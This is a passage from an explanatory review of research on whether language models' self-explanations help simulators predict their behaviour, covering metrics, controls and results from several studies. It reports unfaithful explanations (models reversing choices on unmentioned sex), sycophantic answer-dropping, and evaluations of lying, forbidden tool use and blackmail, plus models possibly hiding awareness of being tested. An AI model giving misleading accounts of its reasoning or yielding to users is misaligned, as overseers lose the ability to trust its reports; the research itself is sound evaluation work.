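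precision = (1 / N) × sum over C* of 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

generality = 1 – average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of questions in C*

Here h(x′) is the simulator's prediction for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in square brackets is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The function α measures how similar two questions are. One version divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring very common words such as "can".

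Suppose the new questions are whether penguins, ostriches and sparrows can fly. A simulator who has read that all birds can fly predicts "yes" each time. If the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, precision is 1/3. Each pair of questions shares one word, "fly", out of three, so generality is 1 – 1/3, or about 0.67.

### How an almost empty explanation can score 100%

Precision ignores the questions for which an explanation allows no prediction. Suppose the bank's model gives explanation V for one refusal and explanation S for another, and researchers test each on ten changed applications. V allows only one prediction, which is correct. S allows eight, of which six are correct. V has the better precision, but S is more useful to anyone who has to predict all ten decisions, even if they toss a coin whenever the explanation doesn't help.

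| | V | S |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the explanation settles | 1 | 8 |
| Correct predictions among them | 1 | 6 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| Correct coin-flip guesses on the rest, on average | 4.5 | 1 |
| Correct predictions out of ten | 5.5 | 7 |

As with counting false statements, an explanation can avoid mistakes by committing to very little. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions that an explanation left unsettled, which were about 41% of their main set of factual questions. They used this share to compare ways of writing questions, but didn't include it in an explanation's score.

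Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are, not how many there are, so it doesn't close the loophole. It is undefined for V, because it is calculated from pairs of questions and V has only one. An explanation that settled just two very different questions could score close to 1. The question writers were also told to write questions whose answers they could "confidently guess" from the explanation, so a vague explanation gets questions chosen to suit the little it implies.

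Precision is much better for detecting false explanations. When Chen and colleagues tested this by making a model defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Hase and Bansal had already guarded against the loophole by requiring a prediction for every input, so that their scores would not favour "overly niche explanations". Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, instead report how often the simulator guesses, how often its guesses are right, and its overall accuracy. This shows the difference between V and S, but if a refusal to guess counts as a miss, an explanation can raise overall accuracy just by making the simulator guess more often. A simulator that guesses on 60% of questions and gets 70% of those right has an overall accuracy of 42%. Guessing on every question with the same success rate would raise that to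 70%. One of Hong and Roth's simulators scored only 40.5% on a set of yes-or-no questions before it saw any explanation, which is worse than chance, probably because it often declined to guess.

### Comparing with no explanation

Seven correct predictions out of ten are no credit to an explanation if the simulator could have made them without it. Hase and Bansal therefore measured accuracy before and after people saw the explanations. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated benchmark by Mills, Su and colleagues, also has a no-explanation control, which none of its four explanation methods beat on average. The difference between the two accuracies is the *simulatability gain*:

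gain = A_with – A_without

A_with is the simulator's accuracy when it sees the explanation, and A_without is its accuracy when it doesn't. Either way, it sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, so an explanation that only restates the answer adds no information. If A_without is 50% for the bank's model, V raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, S raises it by 20, and an explanation that doesn't help predict the model's new answers raises it by 0.

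A gain of 9 points is more impressive if the simulator was already doing well, because there were fewer mistakes left to correct. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with – A_without) / (1 – A_without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, its NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. This means it removed a net 30% of the simulator's mistakes, though it may have corrected more than that and introduced some new ones. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means accuracy did not change, and a negative score means it fell. The measure is unstable when the baseline is very high. At a baseline of 95%, two extra correct predictions in a hundred give an NSG of 40%.

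A coin flip is also too easy a baseline for many real tests, because small changes often leave a model's answer unchanged. Suppose the bank's model still refuses eight of the ten changed applications. A simulator who always predicts "no change" gets eight right. If simulators use this rule wherever an explanation doesn't help, and it is right 80% of the time in those cases, a simulator with V averages 8.2 correct predictions and one with S only 7.6. S now has a negative gain over the baseline, and V looks better again.

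S does mislead that simulator on balance. But when one outcome is much more common in the test, accuracy mostly rewards predicting that outcome. S might have helped the simulator identify both applications that the model would approve, while also leading it to predict approval for two that the model would reject. The applicants may care more about the two approved applications than about the other eight.

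### Choosing the changed inputs

Researchers can reduce this problem by balancing the cases. Hase and Bansal balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that simulators couldn't succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model would give it. Mayne and colleagues instead mixed cases with different true answers, which doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will vary. The smallest model they tested gave the same answer in nearly every case. A simulator who noticed this could predict such a model's answers well without any explanation.

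The score also depends on how much the input changes. Mayne and colleagues took six of their seven datasets from existing tables, five of real data and one of synthetic employee records. Each table described people by 8 to 13 features, and the researchers paired records that differed in at most two. Changing one feature at a time is simpler, but it can't test a claim about how reasons combine, such as that debt matters only for applicants who have recently changed jobs. If too many features change, the explanation may have little bearing on the new case. For one model, Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers raised the permitted number of changes from one to three to five. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their changes are about the same size.

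Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases. One earlier method turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Pairing existing records avoids this, but features in real data tend to vary together, a problem that Mayne and colleagues don't discuss. The false explanation "she applied at 2 a.m." would earn some credit if people who applied late at night also tended to have heavy debts, so researchers should check that enough pairs differ in one of these features but not the other.

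Some changes to the question test the simulator's knowledge of the world more than the explanation. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale against a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The new question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the simulator has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which no reasonable explanation about hummingbirds would mention.

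Chen and colleagues tell simulators to follow the explanation wherever it applies and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, simulators should predict that it will answer that pigs can use them, because people know that pigs are omnivores. A model that wrongly classed pigs as herbivores would lose a point even if its explanation were faithful.

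People can also disagree about how to apply the rule. One model's explanation was that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people thought this implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespan for either animal. On the factual questions, agreement between human simulators was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other, at 0.49.

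Randomness in a model's answers limits how accurately any simulator can predict them. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 70% of the time, no simulator can predict its answers to that question with more than 70% accuracy in the long run. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal simulator that always predicted each model's most common answer.

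| Model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The two models look equally good at explaining themselves until the last column, which divides the first figure by the second. Qwen3-32B is less consistent, so the possible gain from its explanations was smaller, and they achieved a larger share of it.

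Karvonen and colleagues deal with randomness by running the model 30 times before and after each edit. Their simulators judge claims that a particular edit will substantially change how often the model does something. A claim counts as true if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moves by at most 15, and they leave out anything in between. They also filter out unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. These choices make the right answers dependable, but the test can't measure how well explanations convey weaker influences.

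### Choosing the simulator

Explanations help a better simulator less. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, though the Gemini sample was smaller. Normalising narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, with NSGs of about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. Hong and Roth similarly found gains of about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one. A gain therefore depends on both the explanation and its reader, as vagueness does. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five simulators, which produced broadly similar rankings of the models.

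A small gain may also mean that the simulator did the task itself without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where language models had to predict how a conventional classifier would label texts, such as short biographies sorted by profession. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet simulators that were given only the task and the possible labels scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because some texts mislead most readers in the same way.

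Explanations then added little, whatever they contained. In one comparison, the classifier had to choose between dentist, physician and surgeon. One method's explanation associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another method's gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Simulators averaged 71.2% with either explanation.

Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Hiding the labels behind names such as "Class_1" forced the simulators to use the explanations, but the best-scoring explanation was then one that merely revealed which label each name stood for, which is label leakage again. Poché and colleagues recommend oversampling the model's errors, using several simulators and choosing tasks that can't easily be solved from general knowledge. Their own simulators were fairly small and didn't reason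 before answering, so more capable ones might make better use of explanations. Hase and Potts take the simpler precaution of warning the simulator that it can't just assume the model will answer correctly.

### The missing placebo

Like the photocopier experiment, prediction tests need a placebo as well as a no-explanation baseline.

The results from Mayne and colleagues show why. Without explanations, their simulators were too ready to predict a change. In cases where the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39% of the time, depending on the simulator. Explanations cut this to between 12 and 20%. Mayne and colleagues take this to mean that explanations correct a bias in the simulators. But "the patient's overall profile clearly pointed to heart disease" might also persuade a simulator that the answer would hold, and so earn part of the same gain.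 The remedy is a third condition, in which the simulator reads a generic text that supports the same answer:

gain over placebo = A_with – A_placebo

Mayne and colleagues came closest to a placebo test by swapping in an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, and most of the gain remained. But another model's explanation may contain real information, such as which symptoms most models treat as important, so it isn't a placebo. This comparison is better suited to testing whether a model's explanation contains information specific to that model.

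*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes another control, in a test where models answered questions about a passage. An algorithm estimated which sentence had most influenced each answer, and the simulator was told that the model had relied on it. For one model, this raised the simulator's accuracy by 16.9 points. Naming a random sentence instead raised it by 4.5 points, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit didn't depend on picking the right sentence. An algorithm produced these explanations, so the fraction could be quite different for explanations that models write themselves. A set of Barnum-style explanations, written to suit any case with the same answer, would be easy to add to either study.

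### Why not just run the model?

Anyone who can score an explanation this way can also query the model, so they seem not to need the explanation. The bank can find out whether its model would approve the same applicant with less debt by changing the debt figure and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and say that doing well on their test is "not useful in itself".

One defense of the test is that it stands in for cases nobody can check. Anthropic, for instance, has used tools that read a model's internal activity to investigate whether the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The best available evidence of how far to trust such tools is how well they do on similar questions with known answers.

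Running the model also requires knowing what to change. In one investigation, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Its output gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. This error appeared in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, so the misleading names had caused it. Anyone could have run that experiment, but few people would have thought of it unless an explanation had pointed to the names. Some people who need an explanation, such as the loan applicant, can't run the model at all.

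The proxy argument seems right, but it gives us better grounds for distrusting a method than for trusting one. If a method can't explain behaviour whose causes we can check, we have little reason to trust it when we can't check them. Success is harder to extrapolate. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between the causes researchers can test by editing a prompt and the causes they most want to know about. Mayne and colleagues note that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A model might explain its heart disease predictions accurately and still give a false account of something it had reason to hide.

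## What the prediction tests have found

On average, models' explanations modestly help simulators predict what the models will do. The benefit varies greatly between tasks, and most of the evidence comes from questions with only two possible answers.

Chen and colleagues ran the first such test of free-text explanations in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts and judged which of two replies to a post people would prefer. On the yes-or-no questions, simulators' predictions were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. On the replies, they were right 85 to 93% of the time. Whether the models explained themselves before or after answering made no clear difference.

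Random guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions, but the study had no condition without explanations, so it is unknown how much of the 80% came from the explanations. The best evidence that they contributed something is the control in which a model had to justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell to 38.2%, well below chance, and empty explanations could not have misled the simulators like that. Some of the fall may have come from the answer itself, though, because the simulators saw that too. The control also used only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so every forced explanation supported a wrong answer.

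In this study, people's ratings of plausibility were almost uncorrelated with precision (0.01). Disagreement between raters doesn't explain this, because their ratings correlated with each other at 0.39.

### Eighteen models on seven tasks

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline and used much newer models. They took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets covered medical conditions, namely heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Three others were about whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank's customer would open a savings account. The last contained moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Five language models acted as simulators.

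Explanations from all 18 models raised the simulators' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. The normalised gain, which is the net share of the simulators' mistakes that the explanations removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Cases where all five simulators were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
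| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The last column covers predictions made with the explanation. Very small models explained themselves badly, and within the Qwen family the gain rose with every increase in size. Otherwise, bigger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but made no difference for GPT-5.2.

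The task mattered more. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma model and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain was –30.4%, so simulators made 30% more mistakes after reading its explanations. Vagueness can't easily explain this, since an empty explanation should leave predictions about as good as before. The model's explanations must have contained definite claims about its choices that were often wrong.

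Two models also answered questions about social stereotypes, which did not come from tables of data. Their gains were 2.9% and 9.4%, compared with about 35% on the main set. The datasets differ in many ways, so it isn't clear that the ethical or social subjects caused the smaller gains, but the average gain of a third on medical and financial records doesn't carry over to all kinds of questions.

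The instructions probably helped too. Mayne and colleagues asked each model for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, and showed that list to the simulators. A model that has to name its main factors can't just write that it weighed everything. The results therefore show what models can do when asked for specifics, and their ordinary explanations may be less informative.

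This might also be why the explanations that Qwen models wrote for users gave higher gains than their chains of thought at every model size Mayne and colleagues tested. The explanations also averaged 135 words, against 722 for the chains of thought, so the relevant reasons were easier to find.

Each model also rated its confidence in its answer. Explanations raised simulators' accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. But the high-confidence answers were correct no more often than the others. Stated confidence seems to be a better guide to whether the explanation will help simulators than to whether the answer is right, especially for the larger commercial models.

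Mayne and colleagues tested copies of Olmo 3 that its developers had released from successive stages of training, which bears on the worry that training on approval makes explanations vaguer. The gain in predictive accuracy from explanations was flat or falling during the initial training on text, but generally rose during the later stages, one of which trains the model on preferred replies. Training on preferences evidently doesn't have to ruin explanations, at least in this family of models.

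### When every simulator was wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8 to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. The label is somewhat too strong, because the count includes cases in which the simulators would have been wrong without the explanation. Still, some of the explanations plainly did mislead them.

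In one dilemma, the car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. The men died in both versions, but neither explanation gave sex as a reason. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could partly explain the reversals.

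These explanations would do well on most informal tests for vagueness because they state a principle, apply it to the case and imply a clear prediction for the next one. But they led readers to expect the wrong choice, so readers would have been better off with a vague explanation such as "I weighed all the relevant factors".

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000, and called her occupation "the dominant factor". It changed its prediction when the woman was Black and divorced, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both details changed at once, so the example doesn't show which one mattered.

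In the wider results on the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. These results don't support the suspicion that models hide their use of the latter characteristics. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

Randomness in the models' answers explains some of the remaining errors, but probably not most of them, since the explanations of the two models tested for this scored well below the maximum that randomness allowed. A fully accurate explanation would mention that the model might have given the other answer, but models rarely did this. In one exception, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing between two equal outcomes "arbitrarily". It received no credit for this in the test, because checking the claim would have required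 running the model several times.

### People gained confidence but little accuracy

All the simulators in that study were language models. In January 2026, Hong and Roth reported a smaller test in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers made each prediction with and without GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question. The new questions were of seven kinds, with 100 predictions for each kind in each condition.

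| How the new question differed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It included an extra relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| It reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| It changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |

People became more confident without becoming much more accurate. Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may have come from seeing the same question again.

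The last three rows cast doubt on the 2023 results. Chen and colleagues also used questions written by language models, drawn from the same dataset, and reported precision above 80% for GPT-4. But they dropped every question that an explanation didn't settle, while Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess. The explanations made no difference on questions of this kind when all the questions were included and predictions made with explanations were compared with predictions made without them.

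Judging by their notes, the volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about who is guaranteed lunch.

Another volunteer couldn't predict GPT-4's answer from a vaguer explanation. GPT-4 had written that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and the new question changed one of the conditions. The phrase would fit almost any purchase and didn't specify which conditions mattered. Other explanations were detailed but irrelevant. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case as an example of explanations that are persuasive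 but don't reveal how the model will answer.

Language models gained far more than people did from the same kinds of explanation, though perhaps partly because explanations made them more willing to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match 50% of the time. People therefore might not gain as much as the simulators in Mayne and colleagues' study did.

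### Facts about the passage or about the model?

In a second study, published in June 2026, Hong and Roth had three small models read a Wikipedia passage and answer a question about it, either with a short phrase or by saying that the question had no answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much different texts raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

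| Text shown to the simulator | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that an algorithm judged most influential | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent rewrite of the algorithm's findings | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single word judged most influential | –1.1 to 0.6 |

The chains of thought may reveal less about the models than they first seem to, because the published prompts didn't give the simulator the passage. Any text that repeated facts from the passage could therefore help it answer the new question. Even the random sentence used as a control helped more than the explanation Llama 3 gave after answering, which raised accuracy by only 3.2 points.

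Most of the gain from the chains of thought also had little to do with which model wrote them. The simulator still got about nine-tenths of the gain when it read a different model's chain of thought. In one published example, the new question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the chain of thought already stated that the passage didn't mention such an office. That nearly answers the question without revealing anything about how the model makes decisions.

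These results may understate the quality of the explanations written after the answer. Hong and Roth chose the second question at random from those about the same passage, so it was often about something else. In one pair, the first question was what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, and the second was what type of group it is. A perfect explanation of the first answer might contain nothing relevant to the second. Mayne and colleagues used cases that differed in only one or two details, which tests the reasons more fairly.

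The study also reports how many predictions each kind of text made right or wrong. Llama 3's explanations after answering corrected 90 wrong predictions and made 51 right ones wrong. The other 1,063 predictions, or 88%, stayed right or stayed wrong. Its chains of thought corrected 332 predictions, made 43 wrong, and made no difference to whether the other 829 were right. Most of the explanations after answering also made no such difference, as one would expect of empty or irrelevant text. An average gain near zero could also come from explanations that help and mislead equally often, so it would be useful for other studies to publish these counts.

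### Summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested models' explanations of longer text, such as summaries. Nobody can predict a whole summary word for word, so they broke each explanation into separate points. If one point was that a summary should include quotations, and a new article contained some, they checked whether the model's summary of it included any. They used the same approach for replies to medical questions.

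Human annotators found 81 to 89% of the expected points in GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries but only 51 to 59% in its medical advice. A larger automated test of three models found a similar gap. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can explain skills, such as summarising, better than decisions that depend on knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers asked for vague explanations of the summaries. Their prompt instructed the model to mention only abstract themes and warned that it would be "HEAVILY penalized if the explanation is too specific". One example they gave the model to imitate recommended highlighting the subject's key decision or action, identifying the factors behind the event's success, and outlining the major outcomes. Almost any summary of such a story would do these things, whichever model wrote it. The explanations resembled Barnum statements, so they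 scored high on precision. They also scored well on generality because they applied to articles on very different subjects.

The medical explanations had to be specific. One applied only to patients with persistent nasal discharge and frequent sneezing whose symptoms had lasted over three months. Such explanations could fail in more ways, and a new question could include all the same symptoms plus a detail that rightly changed the advice. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise who then mentions a new high-caffeine supplement. The medical results are also less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of the explanations into points, and only 52 of the 90 new questions contained everything the explanation had mentioned.

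The summary scores are still somewhat informative, since even generic claims can be false. Llama 3.3's summaries included only 66 to 74% of the expected points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's included 84 to 93%. But the study had no condition without explanations and no placebo, such as a standard list of what news summaries contain.

### Changes too large to fail

A model can also explain a decision by describing a change that would have reversed it. The bank's model might say, "I would have approved this application if repayments had taken 35% of her income." This claim is more definite than a typical Barnum statement, and anyone with access to the model can check it. But a model can still make such a claim more likely to be true by choosing a very large change.

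Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how often this happens. They built three small datasets about income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every possible combination of two to four features. Their method was as follows:

1. Run the model on every case in the dataset, to map exactly where its answer changes.
2. Ask it to revise a case so that its answer would be different.
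3. Run the model on the revised case in a new conversation, and check whether the answer changes.
4. If it does, compare the revision with the smallest one that would have worked.

Most of the seven models' revisions worked, and those of OpenAI's o3 always did, but the revisions were far larger than necessary. On a scale where 100% is the distance between the two most different cases in a dataset, o3 overshot by an average of 16% for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest one available, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of revisions were the smallest that would have worked.

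The loan example shows why such answers are uninformative. Suppose the bank's model approves applicants whose repayments take up to 40% of their income, and it has refused someone at 60%. "I would have approved her at 5%" is true, but a reader learns only that the limit is between 5% and 60%. "I would have approved her at 39%" is also true and narrows the range to between 39% and 60%. "I would have approved her at 45%" is false. The claim about 5% is the safest because it would be true of almost any bank, so a reader learns almost nothing about this one from it. The overshoot measures this kind of safety, and is 35 percentage points for the claim about 5% and one point for the claim about 39%.

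The researchers did not ask for a small change at first, so the models' initial answers were not evasive. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes that were too small to work. On the income task, the average share of revisions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. When o3's revisions worked, they were very close to the smallest possible change, but only about 40% of them worked across the three datasets. No model found the smallest effective change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

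This pattern suggests that the models didn't know where their own answers would change. If they had known and were only being cautious, they could have given precise answers when asked. Unstable answers and poor arithmetic explain the pattern less well. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were stable enough to predict, since 91% of its failed revisions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials when it had to pick the closest of four cases.

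In the 30 reasoning texts the researchers read, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own answer. It wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Telling it to predict its answer to each candidate revision raised the share of revisions that worked only slightly, from 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

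A developer could avoid the problem by running the model on many candidate revisions and reporting the smallest one that works, much as Randl and colleagues kept only rewrites that changed the model's answer. The loan applicant would get a useful answer, but it would come from testing the model from outside.

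## Whether a model's description of its own behaviour is about that model

The explanations discussed so far have each been about a single decision, but a self-report such as "I rarely abandon a correct answer just because a user objects" covers many conversations. Researchers can test such a report by measuring what the model does in many situations, then checking whether the report predicts that behaviour better than a description of AI assistants in general does.

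Blandfort and Pawar did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026, for more kinds of behaviour than earlier studies typically covered.

### Predicting when a model will back down

One of their nine evaluations measured sycophancy, here the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects. For Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, it worked as follows:

1. The model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects.
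2. The user then insisted that a different option was right. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned is its measured rate for that subject.
3. Without showing the model those questions, the researchers described the situation and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.
4. They correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across subjects.

Llama predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in the paper's example subject, and it predicted the same for "a capable AI assistant". It predicted 0% for itself in every subject, so its predictions didn't show where it was more likely to give in. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in, calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.37.

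The other eight evaluations covered general knowledge, bias in decisions about people, exam questions that offered more points for a wrong answer, lying under pressure, misuse of forbidden tools, blackmail and similar misconduct, and two behaviours at a simulated airline help desk. Six of the twelve entries in the pool of models were smaller models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

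A rate measured on 20 questions is partly luck, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't correlate perfectly with it. For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a prediction could reach given this noise. They left out combinations where noise outweighed the real differences, or where the model always behaved the same way, which left nothing to predict.

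They also chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down their predictions, and then scored the remaining part once. Nine of the thirteen predictions were correct, and a tenth was partly correct.

### The same question about AI agents in general

The table shows the average correlation with a model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
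| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves after seeing the questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

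Seeing the questions helped, but asking specifically about the model didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of 0.10 for the question about the model itself to an advantage of 0.03.

The gap between 0.35 for other models' answers and 0.24 for a model's own overstates the evidence against self-knowledge, because the 0.35 comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels out some of their individual errors, while the 0.24 comes from one model at a time. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers and checks whose behaviour they fit, much as psychologists check whether people can pick out their own profile. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a difference of only 0.02. In the first part of the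 data, models had seemed to know themselves better on general knowledge and misuse of tools, but this disappeared in the final test.

When asked about AI agents in general, a model may answer by predicting what it would do itself. The two questions would then do equally well because both drew on self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tried to prevent this by removing the word "you" from the instructions and the question. With the test questions in view, every version, whether about the model or a typical assistant, scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the data used for this check.

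Changing the wording can't rule out that a model draws on knowledge of itself whichever model it is asked about, because it has to work through a test question in its own way in either case. There was some evidence of this when the six smaller models predicted one another's scores on general knowledge. Their predictions about a named model fitted their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The self-advantage of 0.02 is therefore the stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because if models had been drawing on knowledge of themselves under either wording, their answers should have fitted their own behaviour clearly better than other models'.

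Giving models their own past results didn't reveal any special insight into themselves either. A model given some of its measured rates scored 0.19 when predicting the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 from the same record. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be better at analysing such records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the smaller models make predictions from every smaller model's record. They did no better with their own (0.24) than with the others' (0.25).

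### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 – (r / c)²

The share of the reliably predictable variation in a model's rates that is not shared with the other models is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, this share is about 0.21, or about a fifth.

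| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Choosing wrong answers for points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Misuse of forbidden tools | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Airline: passing the customer to a person | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Bias in decisions about people | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
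| Airline: breaking company policy | 0.97 | 0.11 | –0.09 |

The last two columns are for predictions made after seeing the test questions. On general knowledge, the models did badly on the same subjects, so the lack of a self-advantage there is almost no evidence either way. The decisions about people are a much better test, because about three-quarters of the predictable variation was specific to the model and the models saw everything that defined each case. The two questions still tied on those decisions, at 0.26.

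Asking about the model itself did better on both airline measures, where there was a lot to know. That might be a trace of self-knowledge, but each correlation rests on only seven kinds of situation, and the average of other models' answers did about as well or better (0.21 for passing the customer on and 0.24 for breaking policy).

There is another hint that a model's predictions are partly specific to that model. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' average behaviour, the predictions a model made from the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behaviour (partial correlation 0.12). Most of that came from sycophancy and the decisions about people. It could be self-knowledge, or the predictions may reflect something about the questions that the average of other models didn't capture. These results are compatible with a small amount of self-knowledge but not a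 large amount.

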